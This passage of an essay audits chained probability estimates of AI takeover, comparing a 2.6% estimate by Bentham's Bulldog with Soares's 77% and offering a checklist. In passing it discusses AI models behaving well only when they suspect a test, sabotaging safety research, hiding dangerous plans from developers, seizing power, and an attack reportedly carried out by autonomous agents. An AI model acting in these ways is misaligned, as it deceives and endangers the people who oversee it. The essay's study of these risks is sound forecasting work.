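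A period without disaster can therefore be weak evidence of safety, even when everyone is reasoning honestly. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, also by Alexander, considers the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine could provoke a nuclear attack. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, one that each new weapon carries a 2% risk of an attack and the other that none carries any risk. After three weapons and no attack, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%.

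Carlsmith wrote that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. For the three premises that carry most of the remaining doubt, his reasons suggest what to look for:

| Premise | What would lower it | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment is much harder | Training against visible power-seeking also removes it where models don't expect anyone to check | Models behave well only when they think somebody is testing them |
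| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | Developers hold back profitable systems that they cannot show to be safe | Careless developers gain customers and others copy them |
| 5. Complete disempowerment | People detect and contain serious failures quickly | Failures spread for weeks before anyone notices |

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Anyone who would have raised their estimate of the risk if the models had sabotaged the research should lower it at least a little.

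Other good results could be harder to interpret. Suppose a new model attacks less often than an older one, but also remarks more often that it is probably in a test. The improvement could be real, or the model could be behaving well because it suspects a test. Researchers could find out by measuring how often it attacks when it shows no sign of suspicion. Until then, the lower attack rate would deserve some weight, but less than if the model had not suspected a test.

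Some people refuse to give such results any weight. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worrier say in 2018, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." On this view, bad behavior shows that a system is misaligned, and good behavior shows that it is hiding something. But good and bad behavior can't both raise the estimate. Someone who would go from 40% to 67% after an incident and to 50% after a quiet year should already be between 50% and 67%. Optimists make the same mistake if they take a quiet year as proof that AI is safe and an incident as proof that people catch every problem in time.

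A skeptic can use the same rule to question a moderate estimate. Under the forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a commenter considers a new danger that sounds alarming at first. If the estimated risk later falls to 1% for 99% of such dangers and rises to 100% for the rest, the estimate today should be about 2%. This is a good check on a first impression, but it matters less for AI takeover, which researchers have studied for years. The commenter agrees that 10% could be justified if people who have thought hard about a risk are still worried.

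There may also be limits to what anyone can test. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Nobody should test this directly unless they are already confident that it is false, and even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk. A theoretical model would be safer, but it has to include whatever the argument depends on. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test the claim that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. For AI, the model must let the system take almost anything apart, including the restrictions on its own behavior. Experts must also be able to work out the system's best strategy, and each realistic feature makes that harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be invisible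 to current science, whether or not it is real.

Their hypothesis is about AI with unlimited power to pursue its goals, so it is harder to test than most of Carlsmith's chain. His first four premises would have visible effects before humanity lost control. A direct test of the fifth would come too late to be useful, but forecasters can watch how well people contain smaller failures. A good record of containing billion-dollar failures would be some evidence that people could contain trillion-dollar ones, provided the systems had not become much more capable in the meantime.

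## A worked audit of two opposed estimates

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whose reasoning Harms criticized, puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. Soares, commenting on Carlsmith's report, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 77%. Both estimates multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, so we can check both by asking what mechanism is behind each step, whether its probability is conditional on the earlier steps, what causes the steps share, which other routes to catastrophe the chain leaves out, and what evidence supports the steps that matter most.

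Some well-known estimates lie between these two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." These figures may not refer to the same event, because people use "doom" for several kinds of catastrophe. The two estimates audited here are easier to compare, though only Soares's has a deadline. Removing the deadline could only raise his figure, so the real disagreement may be wider than the gap between the two numbers.

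### The 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog, whose real name is Matthew Adelstein, made his estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He named five things that might prevent disaster and gave each a chance of working if the earlier ones had failed. Harms talked to him and paraphrased the stages in a way he accepted as accurate. In shortened form they are:

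| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it fails | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns the large majority of such systems | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods, and developers use them | 30% | 8.1% |
| People catch dangerous systems, shut them down and ban them | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 80% | 2.6% |

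Each stage has a plausible mechanism. The second stage relies mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The fourth relies on timing. An AI system that develops the goal of gaining power will probably develop it before it is strong enough to succeed, so it may make an attempt that people can see and stop.

Harms objects that the fourth stage requires a system strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough to catch. If a weaker system scared people into a ban, nobody would build superintelligence, and that possibility belongs in the first stage. The blogger included a global ban in his 10% for the first stage, so he may have counted some bans twice. Any double counting matters little, because the total would rise only to 2.9% even if he dropped the first stage altogether.

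His conditioning is a bigger concern. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He said his argument differed from Silver's because Trump would very probably get through the later stages if he got through the first three, whereas better methods might well succeed where ordinary training had failed. Harms accepts that he avoided the most obvious mistakes, but replies that intending to condition on the earlier stages doesn't guarantee that he did.

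The reasons he gives for each figure are the best evidence of whether he did. By the third stage, ordinary training has already failed, yet his reasons for optimism there include directing a system's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which sound much like the methods that failed. Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This doesn't change the total, because two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%, but it is a useful test. Someone who accepts both 70% figures but doubts the 91% should reconsider at least one of them.

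A commenter under *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's reply, objected that the blogger had used "RLHF" as shorthand for all current alignment methods. Harms admitted missing this possibility and added a note that much of the section on RLHF might fail as a result. Another commenter thought the blogger had not used the term that way consistently. If the blogger did mean all current methods, his second figure is easier to defend, because showing that RLHF alone is inadequate no longer refutes it. But his third figure becomes harder to defend, because reaching the third stage would then mean that all current methods had failed, leaving only methods nobody has invented yet.

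The two alignment stages also have an obvious common cause, the difficulty of alignment, so we can test them with the two-world method. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and that each set of methods fails 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each still fails 30% of the time overall, as in the blogger's chain. But if the first set fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 75%, and the second set then fails 70% of the time. The total becomes

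0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 6%.

This correction applies only if the second 30% was not fully conditional. If the blogger started with a lower figure and raised it to 30% after imagining that ordinary training had failed, 2.6% is the right product, and the correction counts the same link twice. His reasons suggest that he conditioned only partly, so his other figures would imply an answer between 2.6% and 6%.

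Harms also argues that the shutdown stage needs five things to go right: the AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to unite to stop it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is about 33%, well below the blogger's 60%, and his total would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%. Harms chose 80% to turn one of the blogger's own sentences against him, and the list, like many long ones, includes conditions that overlap or may not be necessary. People who are frightened enough to unite have already noticed the danger, and a long but temporary ban might be enough if researchers solved alignment in the meantime. The objection still shows that 60% is a demanding estimate, because the five conditions would have to average about 90% each, given the earlier ones.

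The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. The blogger gives a separate 8% chance of disaster from people misusing AI, so 2.6% is only a small part of the AI risk he believes in. Harms adds gradual disempowerment and the possibility that one rogue system holds humanity hostage even though most systems are aligned. The second possibility could matter a great deal, because the blogger expects alignment to succeed in about 82% of all futures. If one such system caused a catastrophe in 5% of those futures, it would add 4.1 percentage points, more than his original estimate of 2.6%.

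### Is AI already aligned?

The alignment stages reduce the blogger's total the most, together cutting it by a factor of 11. His main evidence is that today's models seem friendly. In a February 2026 debate, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, he still defended his figure and cited the success of current training.

Harms replies that several models have behaved badly, including early versions of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney and xAI's Grok. The blogger agreed in private that earlier models were better described as lacking agency than as nice, since they did little on their own initiative. This weakens his evidence considerably, because the chain is about systems that can make and carry out plans. Harms also argues that a model trained on the approval of slaveholders would learn to defend slavery.

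A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* answered part of this well, arguing that an AI system only needs to act well in the role people give it and avoid irreversible mistakes, and doesn't need to have solved ethics. Harms agreed that perfection is unnecessary but wanted a higher standard for AI than for humans, because an AI system may end up with much more power.

The events of 2026 count somewhat against the blogger's estimate. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the Hugging Face attack the first publicly known attack of its kind that autonomous AI agents designed and carried out. According to *AI #185*, a weekly newsletter, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that alignment is not keeping pace with capabilities and that models are rapidly becoming harder to monitor. The blogger's 91% chance that alignment will succeed now needs better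 support than the friendliness of chatbots, though neither the attack nor the warning shows that alignment will fail.

### The 77% estimate

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. He gave 85% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 (Carlsmith had given 65%), 95% to safe ones being much harder to build (Carlsmith, 35%), and 95% to a catastrophe following (Carlsmith, 20%). Soares called his own figures quick and dirty, and suspected they were too low.

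Soares's argument for the second premise is mostly about time. He expects alignment to take longer than the interval between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he does not expect it to be the hardest technical problem humanity has ever faced. He also expects people under pressure to ignore bad signs. For example, developers might find a system planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appeared, which could hide the problem without fixing it.

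On the third premise, Soares argues that abilities can arrive suddenly. An AI system that has worked out 90% of a design for deadly microscopic machines can't build machines that are 90% as deadly, but once it works out the rest, it might be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that technologies often improve gradually, and gave the example of the first airplanes, which flew only hundreds of feet. Both patterns have precedents. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares co-wrote, points out that within a year AI went from never having won a Go match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules, and a system can practice it millions of times without building anything.

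Soares had in mind systems capable of what he calls "the Scary Stuff," such as designing those machines, rather than Carlsmith's APS systems. This makes the first premise harder to satisfy and the third easier. Multiplying his estimates works if he meant the same systems throughout, as he seems to have done. But a reader who takes the 85% to be about ordinary APS systems has to multiply by the probability that such systems lead to the scarier kind by 2070. If that were 80%, the total would fall to 61%.

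Soares also tried Carlsmith's six premises, giving them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop from 77% as a sign that he had not fully escaped the multiple-stage fallacy. But about half of the drop came from giving the same premise two different probabilities. Because he was certain that there would be strong incentives, the alignment premise meant the same thing in both versions, yet he gave it 95% in one and 90% in the other. The rest of the drop came from splitting the last premise into parts.

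The common causes hardly affect his arithmetic. If two steps each have a 95% chance, both happen between 90% and 95% of the time however they are related, so the total must be between about 77% and 81%. They matter more to someone who is unsure whether Soares is right. His last two figures both depend on capabilities jumping suddenly and institutions responding badly, so if he is wrong about those things, both figures are too high. A reader who accepts his 85% but thinks Soares and Carlsmith equally likely to be right about the last two premises should calculate

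0.85 × (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.20) ≈ 41%.

Soares allowed for other routes to disaster, mainly the accidental release of dangerous systems that did not look attractive to deploy. He was vaguer about other routes to safety. Most of his hope came from surprises he had not thought of, and his figures leave little probability for them. People in the fault-tree experiments neglected causes that were not listed, and they may neglect unlisted causes of survival as well as disaster.

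### What would justify 95%

Lowering each of Soares's figures by 15 percentage points, to 70%, 80% and 80%, reduces his overall estimate to 45%. This quadruples the chance of failure at each of the last two steps, from 5% to 20%. To defend his estimate, he needs evidence that makes 95% more reasonable than 80% for those steps.

The first premise is the easiest to defend, and if anything its 85% estimate now looks low. Soares suggested that AI able to prove theorems really well would be very close to full human-level AI. The 2026 forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites revolutionary AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics over the past year and forecasts human-level AI by 2040.

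One of his main arguments about alignment is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but humans invented condoms. Bentham's Bulldog finds this unconvincing because developers, unlike evolution, can anticipate new situations and train for them. Harms accepts that this difference is important but doubts that developers will use the advantage well, since nobody can train a system on technologies that don't exist yet. Carlsmith didn't think evolution showed much about how hard alignment would be for people intelligently trying to get it right. The analogy shows that training can produce unintended goals, but one example from biology isn't enough to conclude that this will happen 95% of the time.

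Another argument is that researchers have searched for years without finding a solution. In the discussion under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a commenter asked why this should make Yudkowsky about 99% confident when other researchers who also lack a solution are much less confident. A defender answered that the others placed too much hope in unknown possibilities.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that alignment can or cannot be solved in time. If it can't, researchers would certainly have found no solution so far. If it can, there is still some chance that they would have found none yet. By Bayes' theorem, that chance must be only about 5% for the lack of a solution to raise the probability that alignment can't be solved in time to 95%. If the chance is 60%, the probability rises only to about 63%. Many solvable problems take decades, so 60% seems more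 realistic than 5%.

AI systems might also help with the research. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people could check an AI system's proposals without trusting the system. Harms compares this to checking 90% of a bank's software, which doesn't make the money 90% safe. Yudkowsky adds that people have been unable for ten years to decide whether he or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is right, though both are honest humans. These are good reasons to doubt that AI help would be enough, but they don't show that it has almost no chance of working.

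The evidence from 2026 on correction is mixed. Platformer reported soon after the Hugging Face attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Yet Jack Clark's newsletter describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, and *AI #185* reports that two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. The statement and the bill have not stopped anyone from building more powerful systems, but they are more of a response than Soares's pessimism about warnings would suggest.

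*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites this as a reason for increased optimism about correction, but still gives people only a 30% chance of identifying a misaligned human-level AI and stopping it from taking over. If alignment fails, Bentham's Bulldog's last two stages give humanity a 68% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while Soares gives it 5%. The public record so far doesn't justify confidence in either figure.

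Harms expects that a disaster such as an AI-made bioweapon would lead governments to shut down civilian research and race to build superintelligence themselves. If governments responded that way to a serious incident, it would support Soares's estimate, while a lasting international halt would support the blogger's.

### Where the gap comes from

We can group the blogger's five steps to match Soares's three. The match isn't exact, because Soares's second premise is about how hard safe systems are to build, while the blogger's steps are about whether people end up with them. The table shows how each expects the future to turn out.

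| Outcome | Bentham's Bulldog | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can or does build such AI | 10% | 15% |
| People build it, and alignment goes well | 81.9% | 4.3% |
| Alignment fails, but people stop the AI or it can't win | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Catastrophe | 2.6% | 76.7% |

The blogger and Soares nearly agree about whether people will build such systems, though the blogger is slightly more confident that they will. Their final estimates differ by a factor of about 30. The blogger gives alignment a 9% chance of failing and Soares gives it 95%, which accounts for a factor of 10.6. The blogger puts the chance that a failure then leads to catastrophe at 32% and Soares puts it at 95%, which accounts for another factor of 3.

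Swapping figures between the chains shows the same thing. The blogger's total rises from 2.6% to 27% with Soares's figure for alignment, and Soares's total falls from 77% to 7.3% with the blogger's. No other single swap changes either total as much.

The conditioning error, if there is one, explains much less of the gap. Correcting it raises the blogger's total from 2.6% to about 6%, but Soares's is still nearly 13 times as high. Lowering all of Soares's figures by 15 points as well leaves a sevenfold gap, and that second change would mean conceding something about the facts, not correcting the arithmetic.

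Harms would replace the blogger's five stages with two questions, whether people will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% if people build it is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's figures imply 2.9%, below that threshold, if we count the chance of a later shutdown, but 7.2%, above it, if we assume that nobody could shut the systems down. Part of their dispute is about how to count the possibility that people will become frightened enough to stop. Harms sees that possibility as a reason to push for a ban rather than a reason to feel safe.

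An adjustment for other people's opinions can also change an estimate more than any step does. The author of *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* worked through 11 claims that people use to reject AI doom, and got a 37.5% risk in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. In 2025 the author cut the result to 3.38%, partly because earlier predictions of the end of the world had all failed. In 2026 the author dropped that reason and gave 40% weight to the chain and 60% to the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records:

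0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%.

Cutting the 2026 result by the same proportion as in 2025 would have given only 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the new adjustment. The superforecasters also answered a different question. Their 0.88% was the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2050, which excludes a takeover in which fewer people die.

### A checklist

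To audit a chained estimate of AI risk:

1. Write down the outcome and the deadline. Before comparing two estimates, check that they refer to the same event.
2. State how each step would lead to the next, and keep the same definitions throughout.
3. At each step, imagine that the earlier ones have happened, and discard any reason for hope or fear that they have already ruled out.
4. Look for causes that affect several steps. Estimate the steps separately for each state of the cause, unless the figures already account for it.
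5. Merge related steps and ask whether the combined figure still seems right.
6. Add other routes to disaster and other ways to avoid it, including an allowance for those nobody has listed.
7. Find the steps that change the total most, and ask what evidence supports each figure over one 15 points higher or lower.
8. Adjust for other people's forecasts once, at the end, and report the total with and without the adjustment.
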